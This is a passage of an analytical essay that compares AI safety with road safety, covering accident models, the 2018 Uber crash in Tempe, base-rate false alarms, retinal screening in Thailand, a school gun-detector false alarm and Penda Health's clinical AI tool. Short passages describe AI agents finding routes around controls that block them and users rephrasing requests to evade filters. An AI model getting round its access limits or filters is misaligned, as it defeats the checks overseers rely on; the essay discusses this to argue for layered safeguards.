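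As with cars, the grid also shows what people have overlooked. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* describes a five-part safety test of whether the chatbot detects that a user may be at risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, keeps the conversation supportive and recognises the limits of AI. All five parts fit into the central cell. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, about services for people who use drugs, covers more of the column by adding clinical validation beforehand and continued monitoring afterwards. *It's a conversation, not a quiz* (2024) sorts the risks of using language models in public health into individual behaviour, human-centred care, the information ecosystem and the accountability of the technology. Most of those risks arise in the two outer columns.

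Harm from AI can also unfold more slowly than a car crash. A crash is over in a fraction of a second, so anything that helps during it must already be in place. Someone who replaces salt with bromide may continue for weeks, which gives a relative, a pharmacist or the chatbot itself many chances to detect the problem. Those chances are of little use if no one thinks to ask where the idea came from.

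### Where cars and AI differ

A car has one main purpose, and a limited set of crash tests covers many of the ways it can hurt people. Frazier notes that the Insurance Institute still had to keep revising its frontal test as car makers learned to do well on it and new features brought new problems. A general-purpose model can answer a question about salt, draft a will and write software, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong. This is a serious problem for crash-testing a model, but a smaller one for testing a particular deployment. Drugbot, a chatbot that the British charity Cranstoun developed with the company Substancy for people who use drugs, has a purpose narrow enough for its makers to list most of the hazards. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) describes how European regulators similarly limit each self-driving system to an operational design domain, the stated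 conditions, such as road type or weather, in which it is designed to work.

AI users need no licence, but this weakens the comparison less than it might seem. According to *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026), pilots flew without licences or aircraft inspections for two decades after the Wright brothers' first flight. The lack of AI licences may therefore partly reflect how new the technology is. Besides certifying lessons, a driving licence keeps children from driving and lets the state remove the worst drivers. Age checks and account bans could do some of that for chatbots, and the hospital pharmacist already holds a professional licence that can be revoked.

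Deliberate misuse is a bigger difference. Few drivers crash on purpose, whereas malicious use made up about two-thirds of the failures in use that Li and colleagues counted. The matrix can also be used for intentional harm, and *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* applies it to terrorist bombings of subways. But attackers look for the weakest cell and adapt to safeguards, which road hazards such as ice do not. If a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests this year, it may stop far fewer once people have learned to rephrase them. This is a reason to have several safeguards and to expect the measured effect of each one to change.

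Counting the harm from chatbots is harder still, because researchers have not yet settled what to count. Officials know fairly well how many people die on the roads. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, gives 39,254 deaths in the United States in 2024, including 7,080 pedestrians. For chatbots, the Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* reports on a workshop that had to start by asking how to define the harms and how to measure them outside the laboratory. An AI-written note in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Facilitate Violence and Harm, Raise Mental Health and Safety Concerns* (2026) classes wrong medical advice as an incident partly because it misled users. Being misled is often a step towards injury, but it is closer to a near miss, which a road-safety agency would not count as a casualty.

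Even a good count of injuries has to be divided by the amount of use to give a rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health chatbot injures 40 people in 100 million conversations one year and 60 people in 300 million the next. Injuries have risen by half, but the rate has halved, from 0.4 to 0.2 per million. American roads showed the same pattern between 1925 and 1965. Outsiders might learn of the 60 injuries, but the company holds the records of the 300 million conversations. A conversation is also a much poorer unit than a mile, since a question about an overdose counts the same as one about vitamins. And many people who consult a health chatbot are already ill, so some would have come to harm without it. Of all the differences from driving, the lack of a good measure of use is the biggest obstacle to repeating the kind of research that made roads safer.

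Rapid updates also make the safety of AI harder to study. Farmer could compare years of crash records because the cars stayed the same, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot before researchers finish studying the old one. Eriksson finds that European regulators have already adjusted to similar uncertainty in automated driving by moving some of the testing onto public roads and monitoring vehicles after sale. He describes the result as an experiment on the public. But updates can also make repairs much faster. According to *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, air bags were viable in the 1950s, but American law did not require them in all new passenger cars until 1998. A developer that finds the bromide fault might correct it for every user within days.

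A fault in a shared AI system can spread quickly to everyone who uses it, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. Suppose that each of a million people has a one in 1,000 chance of harm on any day. If those chances are independent, about 1,000 people are harmed each day, and the number rarely differs from that by more than 60 or so. If instead a single shared fault has a one in 1,000 chance each day of harming all of them at once, the average is still 1,000 a day, but on most days nobody is harmed and on a rare day a million people are. There is about a 90% chance of seeing no harm in the first hundred days (0.999 to the power of 100), so a regulator could learn very little from a clean record of that length.

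Kroll and colleagues give a real example of a shared fault. A badly formatted update to a security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Cars of one model share defects too, so the difference is in scale and speed. For shared faults, aviation is probably a better guide than driving. Bauranov recounts that after one crash, Airbus replaced the speed probes on all its A330 and A340 aircraft, and other manufacturers tested theirs.

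The comparison is weakest for AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal and may find another route when a control blocks them. An ordinary car does not do this. The Safe System limits the energy in a crash to what a body can withstand. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to limit what it can reach, for instance by letting it read prescriptions but not change them. This limit works only if the agent cannot get around it, whereas no driver can get around the physics of a crash. Kroll and colleagues do not help with this problem, because they reject questions about risk "from AI" itself as a distraction from how real systems fail. Rejecting those questions does not show that the risk is small. This difference from driving matters a great deal for an agent with wide access and little supervision, but hardly at all for a chatbot that only answers questions.

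### What survives

The idea that people can prevent harm at several points still applies to AI despite these differences. Most of the differences strengthen it, because a safeguard that attackers can evade, or whose effect nobody has measured, should not be the only one. Designing for expected error also carries over. People will misremember a weight or trust a fluent answer at two in the morning, just as drivers will misjudge a gap, and designers can plan for both kinds of error.

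Unlike driving, AI does not yet have a stock of safety measures with known effects. Farmer estimated the effect of stability control, and Persaud and colleagues that of roundabouts. Arbel, who admires the seat belt, concedes that AI has no equivalent, and points to studies in which scores on safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so that a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one. Benchmarks are nevertheless the most common response to AI's risks, according to *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). Measures outside the model are no better established. Kroll and colleagues, who favour such measures, report many competing standards for documenting AI systems and little research on whether the documents make anything safer.

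A road authority deciding whether to rebuild a junction can look up roughly how many injuries a roundabout would prevent. But a hospital choosing between a better filter, a second pharmacist and an hour of staff training would mostly be guessing which would prevent the most harm, unless it ran its own trial.

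## How do separate factors combine into an accident?

The hospital could pay for all three instead of choosing between them. Suppose the filter, the second pharmacist and the newly trained nurses would each miss 10% of dangerous doses (an invented figure). If their misses are independent, the share of dangerous doses that get past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5% of dangerous doses come from a wrong weight in the patient's record, and that all three checks rely on the record. Those 5,000 doses all get through. Each check still misses 10% overall, since it misses these 5,000 and another 5,000 of the remaining 95,000. About 14 of the 95,000 get past all three checks (95,000 × (5/95)³). The total is therefore about 5,014, roughly fifty times the first estimate. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the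 same reason.

If the hospital tested each check separately, it would find a 10% failure rate in both cases, so it would not know whether to expect 100 failures or 5,014. Adding a fourth check that reads the same record would only reduce the 5,014 failures to 5,001. But if the fourth check were a nurse who weighs the patient and makes mistakes 10% of the time, independently of the other checks, about 500 failures would get through.

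### Reason, Perrow and Leveson

The usual picture of safeguards as layers comes from the psychologist James Reason. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace its first version to 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason put holes in them. Nuclear engineers already backed up one safeguard with another, which they called defence in depth. Reason extended the idea to staff and managers, and in 2000 he published a version in which the layers are slices of Swiss cheese and an accident happens when the holes line up.

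Some holes are active errors, such as a nurse misreading a label. Others are what Reason called latent conditions, such as poor training or neglected maintenance, which may do no harm for years. Reason thought managers should concentrate on latent conditions because they can find these in advance, whereas active errors are hard to predict.

Latent conditions can open holes in several slices at once, as when a single decision cuts the training budget. The hospital would therefore probably have many more than the 100 failures it would predict by multiplying its three 10% figures. That calculation assumes that the holes open and close at random and line up by chance, which is how *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes them. The picture is easy to misread this way because it shows nothing connecting the slices.

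The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, explains that Perrow looked at interactive complexity, where parts of a system affect each other in ways that nobody can easily predict, and tight coupling, where parts depend on each other so closely that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A system with a lot of both may be bound to have a catastrophe eventually, which is why Perrow called such accidents "normal". Macrae suggests that the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" fits this account. Trading algorithms reacted to one another and caused a trillion-dollar crash that lasted barely 36 minutes.

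Reason and Perrow would give the hospital different advice. Reason accepted that a complex system can contain more latent conditions, but thought a simple system with poor defences could still be more vulnerable than a complex one with good defences. On his view, the hospital could reasonably add safeguards. Perrow's account suggests removing connections or slowing them down, because each new safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

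Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement, doesn't start from failed parts at all. In Leveson's view, accidents come from inadequate control of the way parts interact, and they can happen when every part meets its specification. Control here includes anything that keeps the system within safe limits, such as an automatic brake, a work rule or a regulator. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four things that a controller needs:

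- a goal that includes the safety limits
- the power to act on the system
- a way to observe what is happening
- a sufficiently accurate model of the process it controls

The parent in the earlier dosing example had a goal, a measuring spoon and a correct answer from the chatbot, but used the child's weight in the wrong unit. According to Leveson, accidents often happen when the controller's picture of the process does not match the process.

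This is why Leveson separates reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires. The chatbot that advised the parent was reliable, and the child still got an overdose. A system can also be safe when one of its parts is unreliable. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. The forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flights can remain safe because crews get real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Reliability often helps, but Leveson argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

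### The last six seconds in Tempe

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a good test of these accounts because investigators could reconstruct it almost to the hundredth of a second. The National Transportation Safety Board gives the full account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software was approaching at about 71 km/h, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

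| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "other" (an unknown object) and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The classification changes to "other", partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
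| 1.2 | The classification changes to "bicycle", directly in the car's path, and the software registers an emergency but holds back its braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software starts a plan to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, at 63 km/h |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using its record of where she had been, so it often treated her as standing still or as travelling along the next lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

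The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and it withheld hard braking as its designers intended. This is close to the kind of accident Leveson describes, though most people would say that software that mistakes a woman for a vehicle has failed, even if its specification allows the mistake.

### Would one change have saved her?

Changing the software alone could probably have prevented the death. Uber later changed it to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes, and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own fix on a crash its engineers already knew about, but more than four seconds of braking leaves a wide margin for error.

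Changing only Uber's rules for emergency braking would have done less. The software waited one second in case of a false alarm. If maximum braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not brake hard to soften the impact, because Uber expected the operator to step in. Removing both rules would have let the software brake 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres from Herzberg. However, another limit made the braking build up gradually, so by a rough calculation the car would still have hit her at around 50 km/h. By Tefft's figures, that lower speed would reduce the average pedestrian's risk of death from a little over 40% to about 25%.

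The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 16 km/h in the other three. These results may be too favourable, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians (69 km/h). But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly. Leaving this system on would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

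Uber had technical reasons for turning it off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Adding one safeguard had interfered with another, as Perrow's account would predict. Engineers at the two companies solved both problems after the crash. False alarms were also a reasonable concern. In roughly the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed needless braking, but braking hard in traffic can be dangerous.

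An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death as well. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and did not look up for 5 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. A later section covers how well people can sustain this kind of monitoring.

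The road's role in the crash is harder to judge. A brick pattern on the central strip looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing, and the nearest crosswalk was about 116 metres away. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Investigators could not establish how Herzberg had reached the central strip, so nobody knows whether rocks would have led her to use the crosswalk. A lower speed would have been a more reliable remedy. The speed limit was 72 km/h, more than twice the 30 km/h that Tingvall and Haworth proposed for roads with pedestrians.

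Herzberg would also have lived if she had waited for the car to pass. She crossed where the law required her to give way, and the NTSB found enough methamphetamine in her blood to suggest that it had impaired her judgment. Police calculated that she was 64 centimetres short of getting clear of the car. But Uber could not control what pedestrians did, and it knew that some crossed away from crosswalks. Its operators regularly encountered them, and its training course covered them.

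The last factor is the company's management of safety. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. In the roughly ten months to February 2018, its supervisors caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, yet they still rarely checked. Better management could have saved Herzberg only by changing something else on this list, for example by putting a second person in the car who might have noticed both her and the operator's phone. Management's decisions determined the size of the holes in several other slices of cheese, so it is misleading to count management as just one more slice.

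Any one of at least four changes would probably have prevented the collision: better software, the use of Volvo's automatic braking, an attentive operator or a more cautious pedestrian. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's safety management, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Robert Sumwalt, then the Board's chairman, put more emphasis on the company. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

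Uber appeared to have several layers of protection, but nearly all of them depended on the operator. The software could hold back its braking and Volvo's system could stay off because the operator was expected to brake. Once the operator looked down, little protection remained. In the hospital example, the protections depend on the patient's record in the same way.

### Macrae's reanalysis

Macrae looked for causes further back, in 48 documents about the crash, and sorted them into five sources of risk:

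- structural (how the parts depend on each other)
- organisational (supervision, expertise and outside regulation)
- technological (what the equipment could and could not do)
- epistemic (what people knew and how they learned)
- cultural (what the company valued and took for granted)

An engineer would be most likely to overlook the epistemic source. Uber's test cars reportedly produced incidents faster than its staff could study them. One car drove on the pavement, and nobody reviewed the incident for several days. Macrae concludes that a company should not run more tests than it can learn from.

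Macrae also describes how the sources reinforced one another. Uber reportedly wanted to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. Its managers wanted to report more miles driven, which reportedly contributed to the decision to put one operator in each car instead of two. They also wanted a smoother ride. In November 2017 they reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per trip, and a few days later engineers restricted emergency braking. If these reports are right, the rush to launch weakened both the emergency braking and the human backup.

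The evidence about Uber's culture is weaker than the evidence for the sequence of events on the road, because Macrae takes much of it from press articles, which make up 23 of the 48 documents. Uber gave investigators different reasons for its decisions, saying that it delayed braking because of false alarms and that a new tablet had made the operator's job simple enough for one person. Uber could have had these technical reasons and also been in a hurry. Macrae calls the framework provisional, and it is based on a single crash.

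### From car crashes to definitions of AI safety

Dobbe (2022) argues that AI developers who look for safety inside the model make the mistake Leveson warned against. Suppose engineers remove the bias from a model that predicts crime. If police still make most of their arrests in the same few neighbourhoods, retraining the model on those arrest records will bring the bias back.

He also applies Leveson's four requirements to a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many of the families fell into debt and some lost their homes. According to Dobbe, the system used data it should not have used, did not account for how a false accusation affects a family, and had no safeguards against false accusations. A more accurate classifier would have led to fewer false accusations, but it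 would not have given the families still wrongly accused a way to clear their names.

The 2025 paper makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report. The January 2025 edition defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", with examples such as giving users dangerous information. Dobbe objects that this treats safety as a matter of reliable outputs, when the same output can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. He adds that the edition defined a system as models plus components such as interfaces and filters, which leaves out the users. He concedes that some of its examples, such as costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, go beyond outputs.

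The 2026 edition defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm, which answers about half of this criticism. The definition now covers more than the output, and it includes the users and the setting indirectly, because the likelihood of harm depends on them. But the users and the setting are still not part of what it calls safe.

Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because safety requirements only make sense for a particular use. This is a convincing objection to certifying a model as safe for everything, but it applies less to a general-purpose model inside a service with a narrow purpose, such as Drugbot. Dobbe also suggests that simpler models may be the better choice where safety is critical. He may be right, but that depends on how the alternatives perform, which can't be settled by definition.

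### Can these accounts predict anything?

The objection that "everything interacts" explains any accident afterwards but predicts none has some merit. Reason himself noted that almost any investigation will find latent conditions, and more of them the deeper it goes. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that an investigator's starting model shapes what the investigation finds. Macrae's five sources contain 24 separate patterns of failure, and a fast-growing technology company would very likely show several of them.

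The investigators in Tempe ruled out the operator's experience, fatigue, the car's mechanical condition and the emergency response as factors in the crash. They also found that some of the dangers had been visible beforehand, including the phones and the people crossing the road. Macrae cites a report that an Uber manager advised colleagues, a few days before the crash, not to drive the cars more than necessary.

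Warnings like these are still weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the crash, because companies that never have a serious accident may get them too. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* reports that accidents in different industries have similar causes. This finding would be more convincing if researchers had also looked for those causes in organisations without accidents. Testing whether the lack of a safety manager predicts crashes would require comparing many companies that have one with many that don't.

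The three accounts also differ in how easily they can be tested. Perrow's implies that complex, tightly coupled systems should have more catastrophes than others, but commercial aviation, which is both, has become very safe. Defenders can reply that aviation is less tightly coupled than it looks, but if they say this about every safe industry, the theory no longer predicts anything. Leveson's account is harder to test as a whole, because one can say after any accident that control was inadequate, though it becomes testable if someone names the missing control before an accident happens.

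The claim about shared causes is the easiest to test, and testing it doesn't require an accident. In a trial without patients, the hospital could run 1,000 known dangerous doses through its three checks, including wrong weights as often as they occur in its records. About one dose should get past all three checks if they fail independently, and about fifty if they share the weakness in the earlier example.

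## How does the setting change the safety of the same model?

A second hospital could run the same trial with the same software and equally good staff, and get a different result because it keeps better records. If such differences are common, nobody can estimate risk without stating the use, the user and the setting. The best way to find out whether they are common is to compare places that use the same model in different settings. Four aspects of the setting seem to matter most: the physical conditions, how often the thing the system looks for occurs, what people do with the output, and how much effort the organisation puts into making the tool work.

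### Physical conditions

Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, and is a leading cause of preventable blindness. Software can look for this damage in photographs of the retina. In 2016, a model by Gulshan and colleagues at Google reached an AUC of 0.991 (1 is perfect) on a test set of these photographs, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician.

Google then tried its system in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The system accepted only photographs above a certain quality, and clinics with few resources often struggled to produce them. Retinal Physician gives the share of rejected images in Thailand as 8% to 39%, and mentions poor lighting, bad internet connections and disruption to the clinics' work. (A bright room makes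 the pupil shrink, which darkens the photograph.)

Rejecting a bad photograph is safer than guessing from it, but the patient still needs an examination. If the nearest specialist is in another town, that can mean a long journey and a lost day's pay, and some patients won't go.

For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose the system catches 91.4% of the disease in the photographs it accepts, rejects healthy and diseased eyes equally often, and half of the rejected patients see a specialist, who never misses the disease. The 91.4% comes from a later Thai trial, and the other assumptions are invented. Of 100 patients with the disease, a clinic where the system rejects 8% of photographs would find about 88, and one where it rejects 39% would find about 75. A model that never missed the disease in the photographs it accepted would raise the second clinic's total only to about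 80. The clinic would gain more by darkening the room so that fewer photographs are rejected. A model that could read poor photographs would also help.

The later trial shows that the system could work well in ordinary clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its results immediately, and retina specialists also read every image as a precaution. The system caught 91.4% of the cases that threatened the patient's sight, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the patients without such disease. The trial had no comparison group of patients screened without the system, so it measured how well the system read images but not how many people kept their sight. Google and a Bangkok hospital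 paid for the trial.

Adoption since then has been uneven. According to Retinal Physician, three systems have clearance in the United States and Singapore uses one nationally, but apart from Scotland's, Europe's established national screening programmes have not widely adopted them. The review also describes a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, in which everyone offered an AI examination during their clinic visit completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. The setting helped because patients did not have to travel elsewhere for the examination.

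The choice of model still matters a great deal. When researchers in London ran eight systems on the same 201,438 screening visits, the systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people without visible disease.

### How common the danger is

Even with a good model, most alarms can be false if the thing it looks for is rare. Two figures describe a detector. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. If a fraction p of all cases are real, then

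share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The table applies this to a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity that checks a million people.

| How common real cases are | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
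| 1 in a million | about 1 | about 10,000 | 0.01% (about 1 in 10,000) |

The detector is the same in every row, so a buyer who knows only that it is "99% accurate" cannot tell whether to expect one false alarm or 10,000 for every true alarm.

The Thai eye system's positive results would also be less reliable where the disease it detects is rarer. All the patients in the trial had diabetes, so sight-threatening eye disease was fairly common among them, and 79% of the system's positive results were right. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 17% would be right in a population where 1 person in 100 had sight-threatening disease.

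Improving the detector enough to solve this can be very hard. For half of the alarms in the bottom row to be real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in a million. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would make almost no difference. An organisation can instead add more checks. If each check also had 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity and made its mistakes independently, two more would bring the share of real alarms to about half. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent if everyone doing the checks looks at the same blurry picture.

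The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. A false alarm from eye screening leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist, while one from a gun detector may bring police with their weapons drawn.

### What happens after an alarm

This happened in the earlier case of the student with a bag of chips, at Kenwood High School near Baltimore on 20 October 2025. The school district used Omnilert, a product that searches video from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. People reviewed the alarm twice, and the second group correctly cancelled it, which contradicts Jiao and colleagues' claim that the lack of a human check was partly to blame.

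The first review took place at the company. The Baltimore Banner reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff thought the image closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the district within seconds. The rest of the sequence comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

- At 7:04 p.m. the alert went out.
- By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police department representative had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
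- At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- At 7:23 the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The principal had received the alert by text message, which the district sent to principals only for their information. The Baltimore Banner describes the findings of a later investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The principal had followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Doing this on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation message, which the principal noticed only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The police department also had the information, since one of its representatives helped cancel the alert and ten of the fifteen people who received the original notification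 worked there. But the officers who drove to the school were responding to a phone call that included none of it.

The police drew their guns, and handcuffed and searched the 16-year-old student. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises a November 2026 lawsuit in which the students claim that the police also handcuffed and searched the three friends who were with him. No court has yet ruled on the students' claims.

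A better detector would have prevented all this, but some false alarms were inevitable because few students carry guns, which put the school near the bottom of the table. According to the inspector general's figures, reported in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the company's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they passed on required a call to the police. Out of every 10,000 flags, about 400 reached the district and fewer than 4 required a call to the police. The rest were not all mistakes, because some were replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look.

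According to the lawsuit, the software also gave a 90% probability that the student had a gun. If such scores were accurate, nine out of ten alerts with that score would involve real guns, which is hard to believe given the district's record. Nobody has established whether the score influenced the company's reviewers. If it did, that would be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

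Charles County, another Maryland school district, also installed Omnilert in 2023, but it sends the alerts only to its security team. The district's director of school safety told The Baltimore Banner that principals "are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. He presumably meant false alarms that reached the police, since he also described alerts about toy weapons. This is one official's account of a smaller district, so it does not prove that the district's procedure is safer in general. But that procedure would have interrupted the sequence of events at Kenwood, because the principal would not have received an alert to report.

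Baltimore County responded mainly with retraining and reminders. More training could help, since the inspector general could not confirm that everyone had been trained before the system went live. But a procedure that allows for the mistake is probably more reliable than another reminder not to make it. Like training, changes to the procedure would not require a better model. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. A further step would be to have the cancellation replace the picture on every phone.

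### The effort to make a tool work

An organisation can also fail to use good advice from a model. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has studied this problem. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officers' notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes.

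In the first version of the tool, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did so in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. In July, the share ranged from 29% at one clinic to 54% at another, although all the clinics had the same tool.

Doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and judged that the model had given potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). At least part of that advice reached the clinician's final notes in 67 cases. The tool reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 cases. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the bad advice. Penda's own audit of 100 earlier cases had found no harmful advice. The gap between the two results is too large to be chance, so the reviewers probably used different standards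 or looked at different kinds of answers.

Penda introduced a second version in January 2025. It runs in the background and shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore the advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied what happened when Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. They report 39,849 patient visits. (Their two groups add up to 39,579, and it looks as if somebody swapped two digits.)

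A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14.

In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits with clinicians who had the tool ended with an unresolved red alert, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). The rate was similar among clinicians without the tool, whose software recorded the alerts but did not display them. Penda then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and managers showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near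 40% among those without it.

Penda used GPT-4o throughout, so a better model cannot explain the fall. Besides the coaching, Penda had made two repairs in the first month. It had sped up the tool, which had become too slow when many clinicians used it at once, and had stopped it from asking for tests that the clinics couldn't do. The fall probably reflects both the coaching and the repairs. Some clinicians might also have known that managers were counting red alerts and edited their notes until the alerts disappeared, without treating patients any differently.

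The reduction in errors has a similar weakness. The doctors who rated the visits saw only written records, and AI Consult comments on those records, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI also supplied the model, paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected those doctors and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blind rating protect against many kinds of bias, but a more independent study was still needed.

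Such a study began four days after the first one ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The Gates Foundation funded it, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, though some of the researchers worked for Penda. The researchers counted treatment failures, such as symptoms that had not cleared up within 14 days.

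Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore provided no clear evidence that patients did better with the tool, but it did not rule out an effect. The result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. One of the researchers told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

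The trial confirmed that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but they left much of its good advice unused. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought that 716 of these 1,000 decisions were unjustified.

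Penda added no new incentives to use the tool during the trial, because the researchers wanted to see how it performed in routine care. Active deployment might have led to better results for patients, but nobody has tested this directly. The first study used active deployment and also found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later (3.8% were no better with the tool and 4.3% without it). Clinicians in both groups of the trial had probably used the first version of AI Consult in 2024. If they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate how much the tool helps clinicians who have never used it.

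### Stating the setting in advance

Developers of self-driving cars specify in advance the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself, called its operational design domain. A company might, for example, limit a car to motorways in daylight without heavy rain. Engineers can then test the car under those conditions. The car also needs to detect when it is about to leave them and respond safely, such as by handing control to a driver or pulling over.

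The Thai eye system did something similar when it rejected photographs that were too poor for it to assess and left the decision to a specialist. But the patient still needs an examination, just as a passenger still needs to get home after a car pulls over. A useful statement of the system's limits would therefore include who takes over and how the patient reaches them.

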